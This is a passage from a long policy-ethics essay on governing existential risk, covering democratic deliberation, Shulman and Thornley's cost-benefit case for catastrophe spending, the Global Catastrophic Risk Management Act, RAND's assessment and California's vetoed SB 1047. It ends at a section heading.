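Cremer and Kemp expect democratising risk research to produce better decisions as well as fairer ones. They cite work by Lu Hong and Scott Page in which a diverse group solves problems more accurately than a group of individually better solvers. But Hong and Page's model assumes that members can recognise a better answer when one of them finds it. Nobody can confirm an estimate of extinction risk in this way, so the result gives limited support to the idea that a diverse group would estimate the risk more accurately.

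Cremer and Kemp also describe democracy as a fail-safe against extreme measures, since voters are unlikely to approve of sacrificing themselves. Their own example of the Patriot Act makes this harder to believe, because an elected Congress passed it. If Bostrom is right about how people would react to losing several cities, voters might approve the freedom tags. Cremer and Kemp can reply that they don't mean democracy by a frightened legislature, and that citizens who deliberate at length would be more careful, but then the deliberation has to happen before the emergency.

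### Replies to Cremer and Kemp

The most direct defence of Bostrom is that his argument is conditional. He says what would be necessary if the world were vulnerable in a certain way, and it is unfair to treat that as a plan. Cremer and Kemp call surveillance his "preferred solution", which goes further than his text does. They answer the defence in a footnote, saying that he published in a policy journal, listed policy implications at the front, and then presented the idea in a TED talk and a podcast. Both sides have some force. One of those policy implications is that civilisation would need worldwide, real-time surveillance to have a general ability to cope with easily made weapons of mass destruction, and a busy official may skip the condition. Bostrom is responsible for explaining the condition clearly, and he does, but he can't ensure that a government would check whether it held before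 acting on the rest.

Another reply is that longtermists often want cooperation. Ord argues for it and warns against reckless unilateral action. Bostrom's "unilateralist's curse" is one reason for the warning. If twenty governments each have a 5 per cent chance of wrongly deciding that some drastic step is necessary, and any of them can take it alone, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will. This is a good argument against a state attacking a foreign laboratory on its own. It does little to answer the objection about emergency powers, because governments can also cooperate in watching their citizens, and in Bostrom's scenario they would have to.

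Defenders can also say that an unpopular view may be true. Cremer and Kemp agree, writing that how representative a view is has no bearing on whether it is right. They argue that when experts are deeply uncertain about morality, it is dangerous to let one small group decide for everyone. The early opponents of slavery were a minority and were right, but they had to persuade others before the law changed. Requiring longtermists to do the same would take away only their power to act without consent.

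Cremer and Kemp are less convincing when they say that the case for strong longtermism depends largely on utilitarianism, since Wilkinson's arguments suggest that rejecting utilitarianism is not enough to avoid longtermism. That makes longtermism harder to dismiss as the belief of a small group, but it doesn't affect Cremer and Kemp's complaint about who makes the decisions.

The hardest reply is that future people have no vote, although on Bostrom's most cautious estimate they could outnumber us by more than a million to one. A citizens' assembly that perfectly represented every living person would still exclude nearly everyone affected by its decision. Living voters may choose cheap energy now and leave the consequences to future people, and a democratic vote would not justify that choice.

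This shows that a fair vote can produce an unjust result, but it leaves open who should speak for the future. Anyone who claims to represent 10¹⁶ future people can outvote everybody alive, and those future people can't contradict him. Our descendants would want us to avoid wiping ourselves out, but they would also have to live under the surveillance system, and they can't vote against it. A government could appoint somebody to argue for future generations in an assembly without giving that person the power to decide.

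The reply that future people have no vote matters less for extinction than it first appears to. Present voters would also die in a disaster that killed everyone, so they already have a strong reason to prevent it, and Shulman and Thornley would limit policy to what present citizens would pay for. The lack of a vote is a bigger problem when a policy that is safe for present people endangers future generations.

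### What the public thinks about extinction

If citizens are to help decide, it is useful to know how they think about extinction now. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) put versions of Parfit's comparison to 2,507 people in three samples, drawn from the British public, the American public and British students. Participants agreed that humanity should prevent its extinction. But, as Parfit had predicted, most did not think extinction uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that nearly wipes us out but lets the survivors recover.

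More people found extinction uniquely bad when Schubert and colleagues asked about an animal species instead of humans, described a case in which humanity died out with less direct harm to anyone, or prompted people to think about the long-term consequences. When told that the future would otherwise be a utopia, participants did find extinction uniquely bad. People who hear about a catastrophe seem to think first of the victims, which distracts them from the future.

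Cremer and Kemp can argue from these results that the public does not share the judgement on which Bostrom's priorities rest, while a longtermist can argue that people come to share it once they consider what would be lost in extinction. But the researchers stipulated that the utopia in the experiment was certain, and no government can promise one. A person may regret the loss of a wonderful future and still refuse to give up much for a future that might be wonderful or grim. The results fit that attitude at least as well as they fit longtermism.

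A government also needs to ask more than how bad extinction would be. A voter may think it the worst thing that could happen and still give it a low priority because she thinks it won't. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola et al., 2026) treats these as separate topics. The distinction matters because beliefs about likelihood are easy to change, as the Forecasting Research Institute found when it asked some people for odds and others for percentages. A minister who wanted to win public support for an emergency measure, or to avoid taking one, could probably do so by choosing the format of the question.

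### The citizens' forums on asteroids

Deliberation is meant to let people learn about a subject and hear from those who disagree, which a single survey question does not. In November 2014, NASA tried it by holding day-long forums in Phoenix and Boston with a network of universities, policy organisations and science museums. ASU News' *ASU-led partnership engages citizens in NASA's Asteroid Initiative* (2015) lists three topics: how to defend the planet from asteroids, possible missions to Mars, and the Asteroid Redirect Mission, a plan to move an asteroid or a piece of one into orbit around the Moon.

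Arizona State University's Consortium for Science, Policy & Outcomes (CSPO) led the project. Its plan, *A Participatory Technology Assessment of NASA's Asteroid Initiative*, called for participants who reflected the population of each region, trained facilitators, and a six-week online forum, but the forum lasted one week. According to CSPO's *Informing NASA's Asteroid Initiative*, more than 250 people aged 18 to 82 took part in all, and they were given written background material.

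Brookings' *NASA considers public values in its asteroid initiative* presents the forums as a response to the question of whether taxpayers should have a say in a programme that they pay for and that might save their lives. Participants got a hearing, but Cremer and Kemp want assemblies to give approval. SpaceRef's *Innovative Study Supports Asteroid Initiative, Journey To Mars* describes the aims as developing the method and informing NASA's decision-makers, who remained free to ignore what they heard. The organisers delivered the results to the agency, and Farooque and Kessler (2023) recall in *How Would You Defend the Planet From Asteroids?* that the outcome "surprised everyone", but officials can be surprised by citizens' views without changing their plans. The project was also responsible for assessing its own forums, and its members, Tomblin, Worthington and colleagues (2015), wrote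 the final report, *Informing NASA's Asteroid Initiative*. This self-assessment is a milder form of the problem with the collider reviews.

The forums show that a government agency can present a potentially existential risk to ordinary people without frightening them into extreme measures or losing their interest. But asteroids are an easy subject because scientists broadly agree on how often they hit the Earth, defending against them doesn't restrict anyone's liberty, and officials can tell the public everything they know. All the participants were also in the United States or online, while an asteroid could land anywhere.

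Openness about the technologies that worry Bostrom most may itself be dangerous. In his story about the easy bomb, the government can't hold a forum on whether to ban nuclear physics, because explaining the reason would teach the participants how to destroy a city. But secrecy removes the main protection against abuse. In the late 1970s, the American magazine *The Progressive* published secrets about the hydrogen bomb. The writer, Howard Morland, defended publication by arguing that letting a few experts declare subjects off-limits protects the people who build the weapons.

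Citizens could still settle some things in advance without knowing about any particular danger. An assembly could decide how much evidence a government must have before it switches on a new form of surveillance, which independent body must see that evidence, and when the powers expire. Kent wanted society to do something similar for physics experiments by agreeing on acceptable risks before anyone proposed a machine. But citizens would later have to trust the independent body to judge the evidence honestly, because they could not see it themselves.

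## Shulman and Thornley's proposal to use ordinary cost-benefit analysis

Even if citizens agreed on when a government may use emergency powers, they would still have to decide how much it should spend on avoiding the emergency. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, argue that governments can decide this with the cost-benefit analysis they already use for road safety and pollution. They apply it to the United States, counting only American lives and valuing them at the government's rate. They conclude that the country should spend far more than it does on preventing nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters, even if future generations don't matter.

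The proposal leaves out much of what the critics object to. *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, which Thornley co-wrote, put the expected number of future people at 10¹⁴. The new calculation doesn't count these people, so it doesn't depend on whether Bostrom's astronomical figures are right or whether creating happy people makes the world better.

### The value of a statistical life

A government agency that puts a price on saving lives starts from what people pay for small improvements in their own safety. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,180 to lower their risk of dying this year by one in 10,000. Together they would pay $11.8 million to prevent, on average, one death among them, so the value of a statistical life is $11.8 million.

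Economists estimate what people would pay by asking them, or by looking at what they spend on smoke alarms and bicycle helmets and how much extra they earn in dangerous jobs. American agencies rely mainly on wages. The $11.8 million is the U.S. Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million. The figure rises with prices and incomes, and the department's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which it keeps updated, now gives $14.2 million for 2025.

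### The calculation

Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. They take most of their probabilities from Ord, who puts the risk over a century at 10 per cent for AI and about 3 per cent for engineered pandemics. For nuclear war, they use his estimate of a 5 per cent chance of a full-scale war. His table puts the existential risk from nuclear war at only one in 1,000, because humanity could recover from most such wars. If the three risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a century is 1 − (0.9 × 0.97 × 0.95), or about 17 per cent. At a constant rate, that is 1.85 per cent a decade.

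Fewer than nine billion people are alive, so a global catastrophe would kill at least five in nine people. An American's chance of dying in one over the next decade is therefore about 1 per cent, roughly ten times her chance of dying in a car accident.

Shulman and Thornley propose a package of measures to lower this risk. It includes prototype vaccines, better protective equipment, an observatory to monitor waterways and wastewater for new pathogens, arms-control work and research on AI safety. The items they price total about $320 billion over ten years, but they use $400 billion to be safe. They assume the package would cut the decade's risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points.

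Each American's risk of death would then fall by about 0.055 percentage points. Across 330 million Americans, that would save 181,500 lives in expectation, at a cost of $2.2 million each. The government routinely pays several times as much to save a life.

Shulman and Thornley then make the test harder to pass. They value each life at only $7 million, which makes the benefit $1.27 trillion. They also discount the benefit by 7 per cent a year for ten years, as if the government paid for everything now and nobody benefited until the end of the decade. This reduces it to $646 billion, which is still well above the cost. About 80 per cent of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive, and their share is worth about $517 billion.

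### Why the moral objection has less force here

The package would cost each American about $1,200 over the decade and lower their risk of death by about one in 1,800. A contractualist, who compares people's claims one at a time, can find this reasonable because most of the people who pay also benefit, and nobody has to bear a heavy loss to give someone else a tiny chance of survival.

Whether the official value of a life applies also depends on the size of the risk. Johnson points out, in discussing Posner's treatment of colliders, that what people will pay for safety isn't proportional to the risk. A value estimated from ordinary dangers may therefore be of little use for a risk of two in 100 million. But the studies behind such values often use risks of about one in 10,000, and one in 1,800 isn't far from that.

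A critic can still object that the money will probably not prevent a global catastrophe. On Shulman and Thornley's own assumption, the chance that it does may be only one in 1,000. If the government spent $400 billion on safer roads at $11.8 million per life saved, it could be fairly confident of saving about 34,000 people. This is the lottery problem again, because the road spending has thousands of separate chances to save lives, while the package's benefit depends on a single chance of preventing a catastrophe.

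Most people who insure a house never claim for a fire, but they don't regard the premiums as wasted. They pay more than the expected loss because they couldn't easily bear the loss itself. Someone who dislikes gambling has a similar reason to favour the package, since it would help in the cases where everything else has gone wrong. The calculation also leaves out the good that the pandemic measures would do in milder outbreaks.

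### Where the 0.1 percentage points come from

The least well-supported number in the calculation is the effect of the spending. To defend it, Shulman and Thornley ask us to imagine an enormous set of worlds that match our evidence about our own. They claim that the package would prevent a global catastrophe this decade in at least one in 1,000 of these worlds, and call this "a low bar". Imagining these worlds makes the claim easier to grasp but adds no evidence, because we know no more about them than about our own.

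The next table shows how much depends on it. The last two columns give the value of the benefit under Shulman and Thornley's cautious assumptions and under the ones they consider more reasonable.

| Cut in the decade's risk (percentage points) | Expected American lives saved | Cost per life | Benefit at $7 million a life, discounted at 7% | Benefit at $11.8 million a life, discounted at 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
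| 0.5 | 910,000 | $440,000 | $3.2 trillion | $8.05 trillion |
| 0.1 | 181,500 | $2.2 million | $646 billion | $1.6 trillion |
| 0.05 | 91,000 | $4.4 million | $323 billion | $805 billion |
| 0.01 | 18,000 | $22 million | $65 billion | $161 billion |
| 0.001 | 1,800 | $220 million | $6.5 billion | $16 billion |

Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 percentage points is a better estimate of the cut in risk than 0.1, and at 0.5 the package's benefit is more than 20 times its cost on the more reasonable assumptions. The package breaks even at a cut of about 0.06 percentage points on the cautious assumptions and 0.025 on the more reasonable ones. At 0.01 its cost exceeds its benefit on both sets of assumptions, and at 0.001 the government would be paying $220 million for each life saved.

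The reliability objection therefore still applies to the inputs of the analysis. Shulman and Thornley say that their risk estimates needn't be accurate, because it is often enough for the risk to exceed some low value. That is true up to a point, but the lower the risk, the larger the share of it the package has to remove to break even. On the cautious assumptions, that share is about a thirtieth if the risk is 1.85 per cent a decade. If the risk is thirty times lower, the package has to remove all of it.

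A risk that low is plausible. In the forecasting tournament, the median superforecaster's figures for extinction from AI, nuclear war and engineered pathogens add up to about 0.06 per cent a decade, although a disaster that kills five billion people must be more likely than one that kills everybody. Ord's figures don't quite fit the calculation either, because an AI takeover could be an existential catastrophe without killing five billion people, and scientists disagree about whether the smoke from a nuclear war would cause a famine on that scale. Shulman himself expects such a war to kill billions, but fewer than the estimate used in the calculation. In the other direction, the calculation omits engineered pandemics that would kill billions but leave enough survivors to recover.

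Ord himself raised the problem of speculative estimates in an online discussion of an earlier version, *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes*. Thornley agreed that it was a major problem, and wondered whether it would help to point out that a speculative but unbiased estimate is as likely to be too low as too high. This would help only if there were reason to think the estimate was unbiased. People who propose measures have usually picked the ones that look most effective to them, so their guesses about the effects are more likely to be too high.

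### Taking the package apart

In the same discussion, Ord objected that governments should apply cost-benefit analysis to each part of a package separately. If the whole package only just passes, some parts probably fail, and a government should drop them.

Of the $320 billion in published costs, about $300 billion is for biological threats, including some $122 billion for the wastewater observatory. Nuclear and AI measures cost up to $10 billion each, although AI accounts for more than half of the estimated risk. On the cautious assumptions, $10 billion for AI safety research is worth spending if it cuts the decade's risk by about 0.0015 percentage points. Someone who thinks the danger from AI is a hundred times smaller than Ord does could still believe the research would achieve that reduction, but only if she were confident that it makes AI safer and doesn't merely help companies build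 powerful systems sooner.

The pandemic measures are too expensive to pass a cost-benefit test so easily, but Shulman and Thornley have a better argument for them. One estimate puts the cost of COVID-19 to the United States at $16 trillion. Pandemics that bad have happened about once a century, so the risk is about 1 per cent a year. Cutting it by 0.2 percentage points would be worth 0.002 × $16 trillion, or $32 billion a year, slightly more than the measures cost. To justify the spending, the government would need to believe that it could prevent one in five such pandemics. That is still a guess, and one event a century is a thin record, but the estimate doesn't require forecasting anything unprecedented.

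This answers the reliability objection for the largest part of the budget, because the measures would be useful against a danger that has already occurred. Narayanan and Kapoor ask the same of policies on AI. The argument doesn't extend to AI research, whose main benefit would come from preventing something that has never happened.

The same general approach can produce much larger figures for AI. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, finds that spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year can be justified in most of the scenarios he considers, even without giving any value to future generations. For the United States that is roughly $300 billion a year, while Shulman and Thornley's AI measures cost at most $1 billion a year. The two results are compatible, because Jones asks how much would be worth spending and Shulman and Thornley add up the cost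 of particular measures. But a finance minister who asked for a cost-benefit analysis of AI risk could reasonably object that the answer depends too much on how she phrased the question.

### Countries with fewer people

Ord also pointed out that the case is much weaker outside the United States. Britain has about a fifth as many people, so it would get about a fifth of the benefit. Its government values a statistical life at about a fifth of the American figure. The same package would therefore have a benefit-cost ratio about 25 times lower in a British analysis. Even if the benefit to Americans were 20 times the cost, Britain would get only about 80p of benefit for each pound spent.

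In Shulman and Thornley's proposal, each government counts only its own citizens. A cut of 0.1 percentage points in the risk of a disaster that kills five billion people saves five million expected lives worldwide, at a cost of $80,000 each. The American calculation includes less than 4 per cent of those lives. Shulman and Thornley see a case for counting foreigners, as the Biden administration did when it estimated the harm from carbon dioxide, but they leave them out so that the argument will also persuade people who wouldn't count them.

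Their other answer is that countries could share the cost. Thornley cites the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Cass Sunstein thinks it succeeded because the United States stood to gain from acting alone, and to gain even more if others joined. Ord replied that such agreements are notoriously hard to reach. If the argument works in most of the world only with a treaty, it isn't quite the ordinary government accounting it first appears to be.

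### What voters would accept

Shulman and Thornley recommend this method to longtermists as well as everyone else. A government that treated the absence of future generations as an overwhelming moral loss would spend more than $400 billion. It might pay scientists large salaries to give up research with even a very small chance of ending humanity. It might build underground colonies whose residents would live permanently cut off from the outside world and train to rebuild civilisation. To pay for this, it would have to raise taxes and cut pensions, medical care and parks.

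Shulman and Thornley call such a policy democratically unacceptable, meaning that no democratic government could adopt and sustain it. Ord objected that this conflates two claims, since a policy may be impossible to get past voters even if it is not wrong. He noted that people admire leaders who saw further than the public did, as in the ending of slavery. He also doubted that any serious longtermist proposes to ignore voters, and thought that longtermists can consistently accept limits on the sacrifices a government may force on people.

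Thornley replied that he and Shulman do object to policies that cost more than citizens are willing to pay, but only when the cost is far greater, both as a multiple and in total. A safety rule that costs $10 million and saves a tenth of a statistical life is wasteful but not undemocratic. This position is better than the definition in their chapter, because an unpopular policy can become popular, whereas imposing a huge burden on people who have not agreed to it is objectionable even if the government faces no consequences. Thornley's concern about longtermists who accept limits is that a government can't use their arguments to work out how much risk it should expect to remove for each billion dollars, as it can with cost-benefit analysis.

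Citizens may care about the distant future for its own sake, and Shulman and Thornley would let the government count that too. They follow the law professors Eric Posner and Cass Sunstein, who argue that an agency should include what people would pay to uphold their moral commitments. The Department of Justice set some precedent when it justified wheelchair-access rules partly by what other people would pay to see them enforced, and noted that pennies each would be enough. If every American would give $5 a year to improve humanity's long-term prospects, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges from which survivors of a catastrophe might rebuild. Shulman and Thornley say longtermists may try to raise that sum by persuading people, but should not lobby for more than people are willing to pay.

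### Whether this is enough for longtermists

Shulman and Thornley argue that longtermists would lose little by accepting this limit, because the best measures for saving lives soon are often the best for preventing extinction, and further spending achieves less and less. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance this decade that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10 per cent chance that such an outbreak leads to an existential catastrophe. The overall risk is then 1 per cent. Safer research would halve the first chance and an observatory would halve the second, so either measure alone would cut the overall risk by half a percentage point. If the government already has the observatory, safer research would cut it by only another quarter of a point.

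The example shows why returns diminish, but it won't satisfy people who accept Bostrom's arithmetic. They think the quarter of a percentage point that seems small to a government is worth more than everything else the government does. Shulman and Thornley's policy appeals to longtermists who expect to lose a political fight over anything larger, or who think they owe it to their fellow citizens not to start that fight.

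They also argue for restraint because people may refuse to let longtermists influence catastrophe policy at all if they suspect that the modest proposal is only the first step. Shulman and Thornley therefore ask longtermists to commit to the limit even after the government has funded everything that passes a cost-benefit test. That seems wise, but a critic who has read Bostrom has no obvious way to tell whether the commitment is sincere or tactical.

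### Cost-benefit analysis as a public reason

The American government already uses cost-benefit analysis, an advantage that no forecast of extinction has. Presidents since Reagan have required agencies to weigh the costs and benefits of major regulations, and courts have struck down rules when agencies did this badly. Citizens who disagree about the ethics of extinction can still ask the government to treat this risk as it treats others. Shulman and Thornley's package also consists mostly of public spending, which is easier to justify to people than a ban.

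Still, many of the method's assumptions are disputable. Richer people will pay more for safety, which is partly why a statistical life is valued lower in Britain than in America. Using one average for every American avoids this disparity within the country, but that is a moral choice, and officials sometimes choose differently. In 2024 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission valued children's lives at twice those of adults, up to about $26 million. It abandoned the policy in February 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth*. Ord adds a practical worry that many of the voters who would benefit from cost-benefit tests find them boring or repellent.

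Discounting raises a more serious difficulty. At 7 per cent a year, a million deaths a century from now count for about as much as 1,150 deaths today. This doesn't weaken a case for acting within the decade, but a government that used the same rate to decide where to bury nuclear waste could justify almost any danger to its citizens' great-grandchildren. Because Shulman and Thornley rely on benefits to the living generation, their approach gives later generations little protection from disasters that wouldn't also kill people alive today.

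For the package, these disputes matter less than the dispute about probability. Reasonable people might double or halve the value of a life, but their estimates of how much the package reduces risk could differ by a factor of a hundred. The value of banning the industrial process also depends heavily on the probability. If the process has a one-in-1,000 chance of killing everyone, the expected toll is 330,000 American lives, and stopping it is worth $3.9 trillion at $11.8 million per life. If the chance is one in a million, stopping it is worth $3.9 billion. Rawls asked citizens to rely on uncontroversial science, and the probability is just as controversial when it is used in an ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

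### What Congress asked for

The United States has made one attempt to get better inputs. The original bill for the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act would have set up a committee drawn from across the government. According to the Congressional Budget Office's cost estimate, *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022), the bill would also have required the president to produce a strategy based on the committee's recommendations and the Department of Homeland Security to run an exercise to test it. A later text from the U.S. Congress strikes out the committee section. The October version in the Congressional Record (2022) has sections on an assessment, a report, a plan for catastrophic incidents and an exercise.

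The Act became law in December 2022, with bipartisan support according to The Honest Broker's *Global Existential Risks* (2024). It is now part of the U.S. Code's *Domestic Security* title, and it makes the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the federal emergency agency responsible for the assessment. They must consult more than a dozen other departments and agencies and report to Congress within a year, then every ten years. The law defines existential risk as the potential for human extinction and leaves out the loss of humanity's potential. Legislators could therefore ask about the danger without deciding what a good future would be, much as Cremer and Kemp recommend.

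The department gave the work to RAND, a research organisation that often advises the American government. RAND announced the result in a newsletter, *Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk* (2024), on 31 October 2024, ten months after the first report to Congress was due. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) examines six hazards. The table compares its findings on likelihood with the figures in the cost-benefit calculation.

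| Hazard | Likelihood according to Willis and colleagues | Risk per century used by Shulman and Thornley |
|---|---|---|
| AI | "Deeply uncertain" | 10% |
| Nuclear war | Estimates for this century range from negligible to over 80% | 5% |
| Pandemics | No figure, but natural outbreaks will probably increase | 3% (engineered only) |
| Climate change | Less than 1% for warming above 4°C | Not included |
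| Supervolcanoes | About one eruption in 15,000 years | Not included |
| Asteroids about 3 km wide | About one impact in 10 million years | Not included |

The two lists of numbers hardly overlap. RAND's researchers gave figures where they had geological records, telescopes or climate models. They gave none of their own for the three hazards on which Shulman and Thornley want to spend $400 billion, and they titled one section of their assessment "Why We Do Not Focus on Probabilities". For AI, they found little evidence of any kind and little rigorous modelling to make up for it. An official who wanted to repeat the cost-benefit calculation with the government's own assessment would have no RAND figures to use for those three hazards.

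This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view of the forecasts, but the RAND team didn't conclude that the government should wait. Willis and colleagues think global catastrophic risk has been increasing and will probably keep increasing over the next decade. They recommend more research to reduce the uncertainty, more international cooperation, and plans that allow for uncertainty that research can't remove. Their list of ways to lower the risk from AI includes human oversight of important decisions, the ability to withdraw a system that misbehaves, and a pause in development until safety protocols exist. They also recommend detailed strategies for risks where the evidence is adequate, and by their own findings asteroids meet that condition much better than AI does.

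Their findings on supervolcanoes show that a good probability estimate is not enough either, because cost-benefit analysis also requires an estimate of how much a measure would change the risk. The chance of an eruption is one of the better-supported numbers in the assessment, yet they know of no credible way to prevent one. For AI, there are many possible measures, but nobody has estimated their effects with any confidence.

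Shulman and Thornley had called the bill a promising step. In November 2024 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *To prevent global catastrophe, governments must first admit there's a problem* presented the Act as a model for other countries, but said no government was yet making a systematic effort to understand these risks. The next report to Congress under the Act is due in December 2033. Reporting every ten years is sensible for asteroids, but by then most of the decade that Shulman and Thornley's calculation covers, from 2025 to 2035, will have passed.

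## California's SB 1047 and whether AI forecasts can justify law

California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047 two months before RAND published its assessment. The bill, by state senator Scott Wiener, was meant to prevent dangers that nobody had yet observed. It would have required developers of the largest AI models to test them for catastrophic abilities and keep the most dangerous ones off the market. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. The public-reason objection applies much more directly to this bill than to Shulman and Thornley's package, because the bill would have restricted private companies, while the package would mostly spend public money.

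### What the bill required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and over $100 million to train. It also covered retrained versions of those models if the retraining took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost over $10 million. According to *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the most advanced models of the time had used about a tenth of the computing power set by the 10²⁶ threshold. Legislators were therefore writing rules for models that, as far as they knew, did not exist yet.

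The bill aimed to prevent "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that a model had helped someone make or use. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from a model that, with little human oversight, did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. Other harms of similar severity counted too. Harm did not count if the model had only supplied information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere.

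Before training a covered model, a developer had to secure it against theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety protocol explaining how it would test for critical harm. Before release, the developer had to assess the model and record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and it could not release a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. It would have to report safety incidents to the state's Attorney General within 72 hours, and from 2026 an outside auditor would check its compliance every year. A violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety could bring a penalty of 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30 per cent for a repeat violation.

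The bill also required a senior officer to assess each year the risk that the company would follow its own protocol and still fail to prevent critical harm. Ord and colleagues had similarly wanted physicists to ask how likely it was that their argument for the colliders' safety was wrong.

### Supporters, opponents and the veto

The bill's findings mention weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks but not extinction, although some of its supporters raised that risk. Current and former employees of AI companies had warned in an open letter that people might lose control of AI systems and die out as a result, and the Assembly committee praised the bill as a strong answer to that danger. The committee also cited a 2023 statement, signed by the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety,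 whose political arm was one of the bill's three sponsors, had organised the statement.

The Assembly passed the bill 49 to 15, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited AI researchers, supported it, according to Senator Scott Wiener's office (*Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*). Among AI companies, OpenAI, Meta and Google opposed the bill and Elon Musk's xAI supported it, according to Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047*, a supporter's account. Anthropic told Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its harms, though it still worried about overly broad enforcement (Fortune, 2024). Business groups opposed the bill, as did AI researchers from Stanford, the University of Southern California and seven University of California campuses (CalChamber, 2024).

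Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 passes amidst growing chorus of opposition* accused the legislature of passing laws based on "science fiction fantasies". Wiener told KQED that large models might make it easier to shut down the electric grid or build a chemical weapon, and that people are trying to do such harm today. He was right that people try, but the bill also assumed that future models would make them considerably better at it, which was still a forecast in 2024.

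Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected that the bill singled out models by cost and size. He wrote that a smaller, specialised model might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that it ignored how people used a model. A large model doing only simple tasks would face the same strict rules as one that made critical decisions or handled sensitive data.

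The complaint about size is an odd reason to veto a safety law, because it implies that the law should have covered more models. Starting in 2027, the bill would have let a state agency change the computing threshold as evidence came in, but the agency could not have lowered the $100 million threshold. If computing costs halved every year, a model that cost $100 million to train in 2024 would cost $12.5 million to train in 2027, and the law would not have covered it.

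Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but he insisted that any law rest on empirical evidence and science. Because such a catastrophe has never happened, a state can do both only if it accepts evidence of something less severe, such as a test in which a model helps someone design a weapon.

### The public-reason argument in full

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that someone who offers odds on a horse race owes nobody an explanation. A policymaker who acts on a forecast does, because the exercise of power is legitimate only if the government can justify it. Their argument has six steps:

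1. A government may limit people's freedom only if it can justify the limit to them.
2. It has not done so if its case depends on a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject.
3. Any estimate of the risk of human extinction from AI is a belief of this kind.
4. Laws that restrict the development or open release of AI limit people's freedom.
5. The case for these laws depends on such an estimate.
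6. Governments should therefore not pass them.

They add that a good explanation matters more when a policy imposes a heavy burden, and more still when that burden falls unevenly. Their example is a restriction on open models, which anyone can download and modify. A government would have to persuade the people and companies who benefit from these models to give them up because of a speculative danger.

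Rawls would agree that governments must justify their use of power. But he applied his strict standard for factual claims to constitutional essentials and basic justice, and it is hard to believe that anyone has a basic right to train a $100 million model without testing it. Publishing a model comes closer to a basic liberty, if it counts as speech. Narayanan and Kapoor need a broader principle than Rawls's, covering any serious limit on freedom. They qualify it by saying that when a policy has lower stakes, it is less important for every reasonable person to accept the forecast behind it. That is sensible, but it means a light enough duty may be legitimate even if it rests on a disputed forecast.

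It is also unclear what makes a belief controversial. Almost every scientific claim has some qualified critic, and an industry can pay for more, as tobacco companies did. Narayanan and Kapoor point to a better test, from a paper by Friedman and Zeckhauser that separates several kinds of confidence in an estimate. One depends on how good the evidence is and another on how widely reasonable opinion varies. Paid doubts about smoking make little difference on this test because the evidence is so strong. Forecasts of extinction from AI do badly on it because the evidence is weak and reasonable opinion varies widely.

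Narayanan and Kapoor are most persuasive when they say that reasonable people can reject a particular figure. No such figure can be derived from past cases or theory, and participants in the forecasting tournament still disagreed after months of argument. They also suspect that the forecasters are a biased sample, because people who think AI can change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and because a high estimate can show commitment in the AI safety community. They set aside the reasons forecasters might underestimate the risk, because they think the burden of evidence lies with whoever wants to restrict freedom.

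But a reasonable person who rejects an estimate of 10 per cent may still accept that the risk is high enough to investigate. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic accepted at least that much when they signed the 2023 statement, so their companies can't easily complain that a law requiring safety tests rests on a belief they reject. The same can't be said of the people who use open models, whom Narayanan and Kapoor are worried about, because they didn't sign the statement.

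### What the bill would have cost open models

SB 1047 did not ban open models. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection stressed that the bill's shutdown requirement applied only to copies the developer controlled. But the bill also required developers to plan for the possibility that others would modify a model in a way that might cause critical harm, and nobody can take back a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

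The committee doubted that a developer could guarantee a model's safety after other people had retrained it. It noted that, according to OpenAI, a model's behaviour starts to change after 50 to 100 training examples, which the committee put at roughly 200,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). By leaked and possibly unreliable figures, GPT-4 was originally trained on 13 trillion tokens, or 65 million times as many. Retraining on so little data costs very little, so a developer would have to guard against the many people who could afford it.

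Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the burden would have fallen hardest on developers who publish their models and on the researchers and small firms that rely on them. Companies that sell access to a model on their own servers would have had an easier time, because they can watch for misuse and correct faults. This uneven burden obliges the government to show that a lighter rule would not work, but it doesn't make such a law illegitimate, since pollution rules also cost some firms far more than others.

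### Whether the case depends on extinction

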